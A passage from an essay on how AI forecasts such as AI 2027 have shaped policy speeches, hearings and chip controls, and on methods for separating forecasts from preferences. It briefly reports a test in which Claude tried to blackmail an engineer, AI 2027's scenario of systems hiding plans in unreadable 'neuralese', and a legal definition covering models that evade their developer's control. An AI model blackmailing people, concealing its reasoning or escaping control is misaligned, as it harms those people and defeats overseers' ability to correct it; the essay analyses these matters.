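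The project gave a better answer in July 2026 with Plan A, which calls for a "verified slowdown" instead of a race, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. But Plan A came 15 months after AI 2027, and many people who remember the first scenario won't have read the second. An experiment could show what readers take from AI 2027 by asking people whether they favour racing or slowing down, giving half of them the scenario, and then asking everyone again.

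### Forecasts in speeches, hearings and research funding

The best-documented official use of an AI forecast is a May 2025 speech on the EU budget by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. She said people had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, then added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." More than 70 scientists asked her to withdraw the statement, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, and the number of signatories later passed 200. In their letter, reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), the scientists cite the Commission's disclosure that von der Leyen had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and they call those statements marketing.

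Nvidia sells more chips if governments expect human-level reasoning next year. Sarma and colleagues want to avoid such conflicts of interest, so they recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The report gives another example from testing. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its new model's score.

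Independence would remove one source of bias, but a forecast could still be wrong. Given AI's recent results in mathematics, von der Leyen's prediction has held up much better than the scientists' dismissal of it. Independence is also hard to achieve. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

The speech itself reaches only the second step. Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that such speculation has already entered policy. They point to the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission predicts that the next generation of models will bring a leap in capabilities. But the Commission published that plan in April, a month before the speech. Both may reflect the same optimism, and nobody has shown that the plan would have been different if its writers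 had still expected human-level reasoning in 2050.

In Washington, witnesses and members of Congress have used AGI forecasts to support quite different measures. *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, quotes the leaders of three AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The testimony argues for protecting these companies' trade secrets and for having the government monitor what they build. The companies would welcome the protection but might not welcome the monitoring.

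In June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a discussion that one observer, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, called the most "AGI-serious" in the history of Congress. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which humans fight an army of machines, and said that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Abby Babby (2025) reports in *You should update on how DC is talking about AI* that Krishnamoorthi also announced work on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AI to follow human values, and that a Republican member warned of China automating AI research.

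Automated research is also the turning point in AI 2027, but the idea is decades older, so the warning doesn't show that anyone on the committee had read the scenario. Members also asked about a test in which Anthropic's Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer, which is evidence about an existing model rather than a forecast. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Krishnamoorthi and the committee's chair introduced a bill around the same time to stop the US government from using Chinese AI models. Someone who expects AGI in 2100 could support that bill as easily as someone who expects it soon.

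Britain's AI Security Institute may come closer to the third step. With Canada's institute, companies and philanthropic funders, it backs the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI under control. A position paper by AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that objects to treating AGI as inevitable, quotes the project's rationale that today's methods "are likely insufficient for the systems of tomorrow". Funders would have little reason to pay for this research if they expected AI to stop improving. But the project doesn't depend on a particular date, and no one has traced it to a particular forecast or expert panel. Expert panels have an even smaller documented role. The closest example is the Government Office for Science's scenarios, which officials can use to test their plans.

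### Can talk of a race start one?

The strongest case that expectations about AGI changed a major policy concerns American limits on chip exports to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026) reports that after the release of ChatGPT, key members of the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it first lasting dominance. If all three beliefs are true, it makes sense to deny China the chips it needs. Under President Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, wanted to sell American technology as widely as possible.

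Two administrations with different timelines therefore preferred different policies, as we would expect if timelines mattered. However, the Biden administration introduced its first sweeping chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Some of the officials involved had worried about advanced AI for years, so earlier forecasts may have played a part, but so did ordinary military rivalry. Under Trump, policy preferences could also have influenced timelines, since an official who wants Nvidia to sell more chips abroad has a reason to doubt that AGI is near. This case plausibly reaches the third step, but the evidence doesn't prove that it does.

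Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher whose work Transformer draws on, argues that the story of a race to decisive advantage is a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. This would work much like Merton's bank run. If American officials wrongly believed that China was racing to build AGI, they might restrict its access to chips and urge their own companies to move faster. Chinese officials might then conclude that the US wants to dominate them, and so spend more on AGI and worry less about safety.

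Supporting this claim requires showing that China was not already racing and that American talk pushed it towards doing so. On the first point, Transformer notes that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a large state project to build AGI would require. But the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, and a government could keep such a project secret, so published plans can't settle whether China was already racing.

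The most direct evidence on the second point is an anecdote. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the US action plan came out in July 2025. A Chinese participant told her that its opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. China's five-year plan of March 2026 then promised to explore paths to general AI. We would expect this kind of change if Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is right, but the plan's wording is cautious, and rapid progress in AI could explain the change just as well.

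Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that "deep hype" about AGI makes regulation look obsolete and private companies look like the rightful guardians of the technology. Deep hype is the promise that AGI will transform civilisation at some undefined time. Unlike ordinary hype about a product due soon, this promise can't be shown to have failed, so money and attention keep coming.

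The analysis is based on statements by people trying to build AGI. These statements show what the speakers promise and what they stand to gain, but not what any official did in response. Some of the promises are now specific enough to check. For example, the deadline for Amodei's forecast in the CSET testimony is the end of 2027.

### Forecasts as justification

Officials may also cite forecasts to support decisions they have already made, which would explain most of these cases at least as well. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks then said that R1 showed Trump "was right to rescind" the order, but the model came out too late to have plausibly informed that decision.

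The story of a race with China is particularly useful for justifying policies people already want. Mark Zuckerberg used it before the Senate in 2018 to argue against restricting facial recognition. Since then, people have used it to argue both for limiting chip exports and for expanding them. Samm Sacks told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that mentioning China can get almost any proposal through. Critics of AGI forecasts also disagree about how the forecasts affect regulation. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks they weaken it, while Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that they draw regulators' attention to hypothetical systems and away from workers and surveillance. Both can be right if people use the same forecast to argue for what they already wanted.

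Sarma and colleagues report that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because they can't learn from a probability alone what their choices would change. This underuse also makes it more likely that a forecast cited in a speech is there to support a position the speaker already held. They add that people with different goals can act differently on the same forecast, so an official who changes policy after reading one may have changed goals rather than expectations.

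Attempts at persuasion sometimes fail. In 2017, Altman warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that the warning was only a sales pitch.

A forecast that an official uses only to justify a decision can still affect policy. Von der Leyen may have wanted to spend more on AI before she heard what the chief executives expected, but the forecast of "next year" might have persuaded a member of the European Parliament who was undecided about the budget. To test this, researchers would have to study the audience as well as the speaker. The clearest evidence that a forecast influenced officials themselves would be a decision that went against their earlier position or their interests, with dated documents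 showing that the forecast came first.

### When a warning prevents what it describes

Some forecasters hope that publishing a forecast will help prevent it from coming true. In AI 2027, a company lets its AI systems reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read, which helps the systems hide their plans. The AI Futures Project hoped that researchers facing the same choice would think, "isn't this the decision that doomed humanity in that AI 2027 thing?" If that thought led them to stick to readable reasoning, the scenario would look less accurate because it had influenced their decision.

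Scoring such a warning as a plain error would be unfair. Suppose a group gives a 60 per cent chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 if companies adopt neuralese, and a 10 per cent chance if they don't. It thinks companies are 80 per cent likely to adopt it, so its overall forecast is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 per cent. A critic gives a 5 per cent chance either way. Companies read the warning and avoid neuralese, and no accident happens. The table shows the Brier scores, where lower is better.

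| Forecast of an accident | Group | Group's score | Critic | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 50% | 0.25 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| If companies avoid neuralese (what happened) | 10% | 0.01 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| If companies adopt neuralese | 60% | Unknown | 5% | Unknown |

The critic seems a hundred times better on the overall forecast, but the two are close on what companies actually did. The claim they really disagreed about remains untested. Researchers could still learn something about it from small experiments with neuralese, or from a company that ignored the warning, much as Merton compared unions that admitted Black workers with those that didn't.

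The group still deserves some blame, though. If it could have foreseen that companies would listen, it should have put the chance of neuralese well below 80 per cent. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) likewise criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI for including feedback that makes the danger worse but leaving out the protests, political conflict and changes of mind that might slow it down. Jedlička even suggests that the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology does. A forecaster who ignores predictable reactions has made a mistake, unless the forecast was explicitly about what happens if nobody acts.

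This defence is open to abuse, since any forecaster whose disaster fails to arrive can claim that the warning worked. Forecasters who claim this should have to meet the same four-step standard as those who claim that a forecast fulfilled itself. AI 2027's predictions for 2025 proved too fast, and by the end of that year Kokotajlo had moved his estimate for AGI from around 2027 to around 2030. These predictions should count as ordinary misses, because the US government was trying to speed AI up at the time and there is no sign that any company slowed down because of the scenario.

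## Which methods keep forecasts and preferences apart?

Organisers of foresight exercises can use at least eight methods to keep forecasts and preferences apart. Some change the question, and others change who answers it, when they answer or what they gain from being right. Most come from outside AI, and the evidence for them ranges from dozens of scored studies to a single case.

### Two ratings for each statement

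The easiest method is to replace "Do you agree that this will happen?" with two questions, one about how likely the outcome is and one about how good it would be.

Mangelkramer (2024), in *Options for making responsive future strategy to foster sustainability transitions*, applied this to German farming and food. In the first two rounds, experts rated the desirability, probability and risks of 15 statements taken from European Commission foresight studies. Mangelkramer then picked three statements with a large gap between desirability and probability, and added a third round in which the panel had to explain the gaps. Of 560 experts invited, 52 completed the first round, 32 the second and 21 the third.

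| Statement about Germany | Desirability (1–5) | Probability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| The land needed to feed each person falls by 70% | 4.08 | 2.12 |
| People buy 60% of their daily groceries online | 2.12 | 3.54 |
| People rely on digital technology to choose their food, and share the data with doctors, employers or insurers | 1.82 | 3.35 |

In the third round, panellists saw histograms of the earlier ratings and explained in writing why the gap between desirability and probability existed. They thought the fall in land use was improbable because Germans eat a lot of meat and are reluctant to change, the technology isn't ready, and regulation doesn't favour new ways of producing food. They then suggested remedies, such as making the price of animal products reflect their environmental costs. Mangelkramer argues that foresight studies usually carry forward the most desirable or the most probable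 items and neglect those where the two ratings diverge. Here the panellists' explanations gave the organisers a list of obstacles, which is more useful to a ministry than an average rating.

The probability scale was less successful. Panellists chose one of four periods, from 2022–2032 to 2055–2065, or "never", and Mangelkramer reversed the scores so that they ran from 1 for "never" to 5 for the earliest period. A panellist could not report a 30 per cent chance of the change ever happening. The averages are also hard to interpret. If half the panel answers "2033–2043" (4 points) and half answers "never" (1 point), the average is 2.5. A panel split evenly between "2044–2054" (3 points) and "2055–2065" (2 points) has the same average, although everyone on it expects the change to happen.

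The third round mixed forecasts and preferences again to some extent. Panellists judged whether their recommendations would make the fall in land use more probable and the other two developments more desirable. Mangelkramer treated convergence between the ratings as a sign that the panel had found promising options. But people tend to think well of their own proposals. Also, a panellist who likes online grocery shopping more once small shops are protected is rating a different future from the one in the original statement.

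Separate ratings also don't stop wishes from affecting forecasts. Ecken and colleagues found desirability bias in six Delphi surveys that had recorded probability and desirability separately. In the German study, the panel rated nearly all the more desirable statements as fairly probable, but the ratings aren't enough to tell whether the panel was hopeful or well informed. Separate ratings do let researchers look for the bias, as Ecken and colleagues did. However, in the policy Delphi studies that Vicente Oliva reviewed, researchers often neglected to examine panellists' confidence or optimism.

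### Different people for facts and values

In 1974 the Denver Police Department decided to replace its round-nosed bullets, which it thought too weak to stop a person from shooting back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which flattens on impact, and argued that it would stop people more effectively, penetrate less deeply and be less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union and groups representing minorities replied that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets, which cause worse injuries. Both sides brought ballistics experts to the public hearings that followed. One proposal, the *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned the new bullets.

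Everyone was arguing about which bullet to buy. As the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman pointed out in 1976, this had turned policymakers into unqualified ballistics experts, and ballistics experts into poor policymakers. An expert who said "buy the hollow-point" was combining an estimate of what the bullet would do with an opinion about how much harm the police should be prepared to cause. Hammond and Adelman divided the work differently:

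1. They found out from the policymakers what mattered in a bullet. The answer was how well it stopped people, how badly it was likely to injure them, and how much it endangered bystanders.
2. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on these three qualities, without having to recommend one.
3. The researchers gave the three qualities equal weight and calculated an overall score for each bullet.

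The calculation identified a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to cause serious injury or endanger bystanders. The police and the city council both accepted it. One bullet could be better for both officers and bystanders because how well it stops someone depends largely on the width of the entry wound, while the danger to bystanders depends on how far it penetrates. The public argument had treated officers' safety and the public's safety as a direct trade-off.

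In this example of the scoring, the ratings are invented and run from 0 to 100. Injury and danger are bad, so the researcher subtracts those ratings from 100 before averaging.

| Bullet | Stops people | Injury | Danger to bystanders | Score, equal weights | Score, 80% weight on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old round-nosed | 40 | 50 | 60 | 43.3 | 41.0 |
| New bullet A | 75 | 80 | 30 | 55.0 | 69.0 |
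| New bullet B | 60 | 40 | 35 | 61.7 | 60.5 |

A councillor who cares mostly about stopping power, and gives injury and danger a weight of 10 per cent each, prefers A, while one who weights all three equally prefers B. They can accept all the experts' numbers and still disagree, so consulting more experts won't settle the matter. But they agree that either new bullet is better than the old one, which they might never have noticed while arguing about A and B.

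Calculating the score also avoids disagreements caused by inconsistent judgment, because a formula applies the weights the same way every time. In laboratory experiments on conflict by the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer, pairs of people with different rules for making a judgment gradually adopted similar rules, but they kept disagreeing because they applied the new rules inconsistently.

The Denver study is persuasive evidence about how to settle a dispute, but much weaker evidence about accuracy. The city's acceptance of the bullet doesn't show that the ballistics experts were right, and no second city used the old procedure for comparison. Equal weighting is also a value judgment, even if it looks neutral. And AI panels have a harder task than the ballistics experts did, because they can't test a 2035 AI system the way the experts could test a bullet.

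#### Can experts leave their values out?

Some philosophers think the division of labour rests on a mistake. *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning* argues that science should replace the ideal of being value-free with one that still protects what people value in expert reasoning. A common argument for this view is that an expert who declares a bullet "safe" has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, objects that this argument treats risk assessment as a series of tests in which the assessor accepts or rejects a hypothesis, which describes the work poorly and is a poor guide to doing it.

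For forecasting panels, MacGillivray's side has the stronger argument. An expert can report a 30 per cent chance of serious injury and leave the council to decide whether that is acceptable. Values still affect the forecast when somebody decides what counts as serious or which data to leave out. A strict division can hide those choices by labelling them technical, and so give experts control over matters on which they have no special authority.

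In *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981) propose the more modest standard of removing only blatant value statements from factual ones. In their view, critics have confused matters by assuming that the separation must be total, since values that all sides share, or that are too subtle to affect a practical decision, do no harm. This is a sensible standard for a foresight report, though people who share a value may not notice it. In the European AI policy Delphi, for example, hardly anyone would have objected to the word "robust" in the statement about global governance.

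Hammond continued to defend the separation. The 1992 article *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge* attributes the lack of separation to a failure to deal with uncertainty explicitly, and lists wasted knowledge and needless disputes among the results. That explanation fits Denver, where each side could find an expert to support its preferred bullet as long as nobody had to put numbers on the separate effects.

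### Separate stages

Organisers who can't recruit two panels can have one group make forecasts and state preferences at different times. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, does this in its Futures Literacy Labs, workshops in which people examine the assumptions behind their ideas about the future. A lab on AI in schools in 2040 might run as follows.

Participants first describe the 2040 they expect and then, as a separate exercise, the 2040 they hope for. Facilitators then give them an unfamiliar future that fits neither description, perhaps one where schools no longer group children by age, and ask them to work out what life there would be like. Finally, participants compare the three futures and look for assumptions they hadn't noticed. A teacher might discover that schools still had exams in both the future they expected and the one they hoped for.

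The two opening tasks address the problem in the Hungarian backcasting study, where participants described an ideal future and the researchers then had to infer what the participants expected. The tasks also give people with strong hopes a place to express them. But UNESCO designed the labs to make people more aware of how they think about the future, and a group's description of 2040 isn't a forecast until somebody attaches probabilities to it. The evidence is mostly case reports by people who ran labs. These reports can show that participants found the exercise useful, but not that their expectations became less hopeful.

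The order of the tasks may also matter. A group that forecasts first may then hope for something close to its forecast, and a group that starts with its hopes may carry them into its forecast. Organisers could have half the tables start with forecasts and half with hopes, then compare the results. They also have to keep the two stages apart when they write the report. The European Economic and Social Committee held its two workshops on AI at work three months apart, but the scenarios from the first still contained advice.

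### Forecasts with and without the policy

A plain forecast of AI accidents includes an unstated guess about what governments will do. A panellist who hopes for a strict law may assume it will pass and so forecast few accidents. In a paired conditional question, the organisers ask for one forecast assuming the law passes and another assuming it doesn't. The difference between the two is the panellist's estimate of how the law would affect accidents, which people can discuss without agreeing on whether they want the law.

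The pair also provides a check on the plain forecast. Suppose a panellist gives a 12 per cent chance that an AI system will cause more than €1 billion of damage in the EU by 2030 if companies have to report incidents, and 20 per cent if they don't. She thinks the reporting law has an even chance of passing. Her overall forecast should then be:

0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 20 = 16%

If she had earlier said 8 per cent, one of her answers must be wrong, because an overall forecast can't be lower than both of its parts. The organisers can ask her which one she wants to change. Nobody would have seen the mismatch without the pair, though hope is only one possible cause of it.

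The 272-expert survey of AI risks used paired scenarios, and the panel's estimates of catastrophe were much lower in the one with extra safeguards. This shows that experts can answer such questions, but not that the safeguards would have that effect. People who answer both questions side by side can guess that the organisers expect a difference, and those who support a policy have a reason to report one.

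Organisers could avoid this by showing each question to a random half of the panel, but a small panel's estimates would then be too imprecise. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and 30 people split into two groups of 15, the estimated effect of the policy has a standard error of 7.3 points. If all 30 answer both questions and their two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is only 2.3 points. Most policies a panel will discuss have effects of a few points, so a typical Delphi survey would have to ask everyone both questions side by side and accept the bias.

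The more serious weakness, as in the example of the two retraining programmes, is that nobody can score the forecast for the option that wasn't chosen. A panellist who wants the law can therefore exaggerate the danger of a Europe without it, and if the law passes, the exaggeration won't lower their score.

### Questions that someone can check

Organisers can score a forecast once the answer is known if the question has a date, a source for the answer and only two possible results. An example is "By the end of 2028, will the European Medicines Agency approve a drug whose developer states that AI proposed the molecule?" A vague statement such as "AI tools will transform medicine" lets a hopeful panellist be right whatever happens. After scoring enough questions, organisers can see whether a panellist's errors lean towards what they want.

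The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology, has combined such questions with openly hopeful scenarios. Its AI Pathways project has two scenarios. In one, societies get many of the expected benefits of AGI from powerful AI tools that have little ability to act on their own. The other describes "d/acc" (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), in which progress comes from many independent groups and favours technologies that protect people. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both after interviews and feedback from 26 contributors.

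The institute says it isn't prescribing a preferred outcome, and describes both futures as plausible under specific conditions. But the project belongs to a programme called Existential Hope, and the institute wants readers to consider which paths are worth pursuing. So it turned key milestones from each scenario into questions on Metaculus, a website where anyone can publish probabilities. Writers of such scenarios rarely do this, and it lets people outside the project estimate how likely the milestones are. If Metaculus users give a milestone a 5 per cent chance, readers can enjoy the scenario and still know that outsiders think the milestone is unlikely.

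The arrangement has two gaps. The first is that its prize rewards good arguments rather than accurate forecasts. The institute offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments on the questions, so a well-written hopeful comment could win even if its forecast turns out badly wrong.

Separate probabilities for milestones don't give the probability of the whole scenario. If a scenario needs five independent milestones, each with a 60 per cent chance, the chance of all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. If the milestones tend to happen together, it could be as high as 60 per cent. A reader who sees five forecasts of 60 per cent will probably think the whole scenario is more likely than not, but that is true only if the milestones nearly always happen together or the scenario can still happen without one of them.

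Scoring seems to make forecasters better. In a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015, short training in probability improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent compared with no training. But most of the questions were about foreign politics and economics, and few participants probably cared much about the answers. The football fans in Simmons and Massey's study did care, and a larger reward for accuracy barely reduced their optimism. Scores alone may do no more for people whose careers depend on AI.

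Organisers who insist on checkable questions may also ask about the wrong things, because a checkable question about whether people will still feel in control of their lives is much harder to write than one about drug approvals or benchmark scores.

### Private estimates and tests of calibration

The IDEA protocol is a procedure for getting estimates from experts, and ecologists have used it widely. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each person first studies the question alone and writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies in that range. The facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers without names. The group discusses the evidence and what the question means, but doesn't have to agree. Everyone then gives a second estimate privately, and the facilitator averages these.

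Having people write down their forecasts before the discussion deals with anchoring and status, but not with hope. In the earlier example of eleven people forecasting the use of AI in hospitals, the ten who believed the answer was 30 per cent would have written that down before the senior member said 70. She might still persuade them, but the organisers would have their answers from before and after the discussion and could see that the group had moved towards her.

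In one test, 76 people in eight groups estimated 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, and researchers later compared the estimates with what happened. The group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates, and discussion improved the estimates further, partly because it cleared up ambiguous wording. But the protocol doesn't correct for a preference that everyone in the group shares.

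The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for risk analysis that goes further and weights experts by how well they do on test questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, and should expect the true answer to fall below the low value 5 per cent of the time, below the middle one 50 per cent and below the high one 95 per cent. On 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would have one true answer below the low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high value.

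Suppose the questions are about how far various technologies have spread, and two experts get these results:

| | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert A | 2 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 6 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.0007 |

The score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. B's estimates are repeatedly too high, which is consistent with wishful thinking about technology. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score that is higher for narrower ranges, and uses the product as the expert's weight. If A and B give equally narrow ranges, A's weight is more than a thousand times B's.

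Performance weighting is the only one of the eight methods that reduces a hopeful expert's influence without anyone having to prove what caused the errors. It has some of the best evidence. Abigail Colson and Cooke tested it on 33 studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weights beat equal weights in most of them.

However, the test questions have to trigger the same biases as the real ones. The head of an AI company might be well calibrated on chip prices but far too hopeful about the safety of the company's products. The test questions also have to be answerable soon, but someone who is accurate about next year may not be accurate about 2035. Weighting also can't help if everyone on the panel is a B, because there is nobody better to give the weight to.

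### Predicting what colleagues will say

Some forecasts can't be scored even after their date has passed. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, and seven professional forecasters. The median estimate was a 20 per cent chance that somebody would create such a system by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. Since there is no agreed test for whether a machine has experiences, people may still disagree after 2050 about which forecasts were right.

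Caviola and Saad therefore also asked participants to predict one another's answers about when digital minds would arrive and how many members of the public would believe in them. They could check these predictions as soon as the survey closed. They then looked at whether participants who predicted well had different expectations about digital minds from those who predicted badly.

Asking panellists to predict each other's answers can help separate wishes from beliefs by making people consider other views. A panellist who says 80 per cent but expects colleagues to say 40 considers the 80 unusual, and an organiser can ask what the others are missing. The predictions can also reveal knowledge that the majority lacks. In 2017 Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Most people who are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania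 wrongly say yes, and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, so the rule correctly selects it. Across several kinds of question, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

Those were mostly questions whose answers some people in the group knew, whereas nobody knows when digital minds will arrive. Predicting colleagues' answers mainly tests whether someone knows the field's opinions, so if the whole field is too hopeful, the person who best predicts its hopes gets the best score. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are especially likely or important, and a participant who shares that view would find these colleagues easy to predict.

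The survey also shows that answers to a preference question can depend on forecasts. Participants rated whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad, and leaned slightly towards good. Their reasons were largely predictions, either that a moratorium would give people time to prepare or that it would delay safety measures and push the first digital minds into a period when more is at stake. The rating is therefore closer to a recommendation than to a preference, and readers would need conditional forecasts alongside it to know what participants disagreed about.

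A forecast's condition can get lost in the same way. Participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median estimate was that, within five years of its creation, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. But they gave only a 40 per cent chance to any digital mind existing by 2040, so most of them were making an estimate about a future they didn't expect.

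### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed building the separation into government, under the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". In his system, futarchy, citizens elect representatives who define a measure of national welfare but don't choose policies. Anyone can then propose a policy, and traders bet on how high the measure will be if the policy becomes law and how high it will be if it doesn't. Bets on the condition that doesn't occur are cancelled and refunded. The policy becomes law if market prices clearly indicate that it would raise welfare.

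Markets are attractive because wishful thinking costs traders money. A campaigner who bets on an exaggerated effect of citizen panels will lose money to traders who don't care about them. The main objection is that market prices reflect which outcomes accompany a policy, and the policy may not cause those outcomes.

Suppose a government is considering licences for large AI models, and success means that unemployment stays low. The economy is equally likely to be strong or weak. Licences would slightly reduce the chance of success either way, but the government is much more willing to introduce them when the economy is strong.

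| | Strong economy | Weak economy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government introduces licences | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of success with licences | 65% | 25% |
| Chance of success without licences | 70% | 30% |

If traders learn that the government has introduced licences, they can infer that the economy is probably strong. The correct prices are:

with licences: 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 25 = 57%

without licences: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30 = 38%

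The market's prices are accurate, but they seem to show that licences raise the chance of success by 19 percentage points, when in fact licences lower it by 5. A government that followed the prices would introduce a harmful policy. A panel answering paired conditional questions can make the same mistake if panellists think about the circumstances in which a law would pass.

In this example the government makes the decision itself. If the decision instead follows automatically from the market price, the problem shrinks but can remain, because news that arrives before the decision may move both the price and the outcome. Hanson argues that the bias depends on decision-makers knowing something that traders don't, so officials should be allowed to trade, or should announce what they know before the market closes. A more reliable remedy is to decide a few cases by coin toss and count only the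 bets on those cases. Licences would then be equally common in strong and weak economies, and the prices would be 45 and 50 per cent, correctly showing a loss of 5 points. As with the conditional forecasts discussed earlier, few governments would agree to make decisions at random.

Nobody has tried futarchy on a national government. MetaDAO, a blockchain-based organisation, makes decisions by comparing what traders think its token will be worth if a proposal passes or fails. Its members have settled on the token price as their goal, so they don't have to vote on values. A country has no such agreed measure, and whoever chose one would know roughly which policies it favours. An opponent of AI licences could vote for a welfare measure that leaves out safety, so people would continue their policy dispute when choosing the measure.

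### The missing comparison

None of this evidence shows whether people make better forecasts when organisers ask for their preferences separately, which is the most practical question. The closest evidence comes from American election polls, which have long asked some voters both whom they will vote for and who they think will win. David Rothschild and Justin Wolfers found that when the two answers pointed to different winners, voters' expectations were right about three quarters of the time. Asking people for a forecast therefore works much better than inferring one from their preferences, at least when they know how their friends and neighbours will vote.

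No published experiment on AI seems to have randomly assigned people to separate or combined questions about what they expect and what they want. Such an experiment would need three groups, all judging the same welcome and unwelcome developments over the next year. The first group would give only probabilities. The second would rate desirability and then give probabilities. The third would rate how much they agree that each development "will happen", as in many existing surveys.

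Comparing the first two groups would show how the extra scale affects the forecasts. People who have just recorded their hopes may feel free to be realistic, or those hopes may still be fresh in mind when they estimate the probability. The effect is probably small. Experiments on desirability bias suggest a difference of about 4 percentage points. If each person answered one question and answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 390 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. If each person answered ten questions, with a correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers, about 110 per group would be enough. Delphi panels are usually far smaller than that, but many online surveys have at least that many participants.

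The third group's answers aren't probabilities, so the researchers would have to test them on readers. They could show each official one group's results and ask how likely the panel thought each development was. If officials who saw only levels of agreement were off by 20 or 30 percentage points, and guessed too high for developments the panel liked, that would be direct evidence that readers mistake preferences for forecasts. Researchers could run this test in a few weeks, without waiting to see how AI develops.

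## What would a complete exercise look like, and what would it fail to separate?

Suppose a foundation wants to advise the US Congress on whether to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models. It can combine several of the methods above in one exercise, with one panel making forecasts and another judging how good or bad the results would be. The laws and companies in this example are real, but the panels and their numbers are fictional.

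### Fixing the outcome, the policy and the dates

The organisers start with the harm that audits are supposed to prevent. They can borrow a definition from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which covers single incidents in which a frontier model materially contributes to more than $1 billion in damage, or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The panel forecasts whether at least one such incident will happen between 1 January 2029 and 31 December 2032. Three named judges settle disputed cases, because "materially" is open to interpretation.

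The word "audit" needs the same care. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information, and describes four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice. At level 2, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and look at the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

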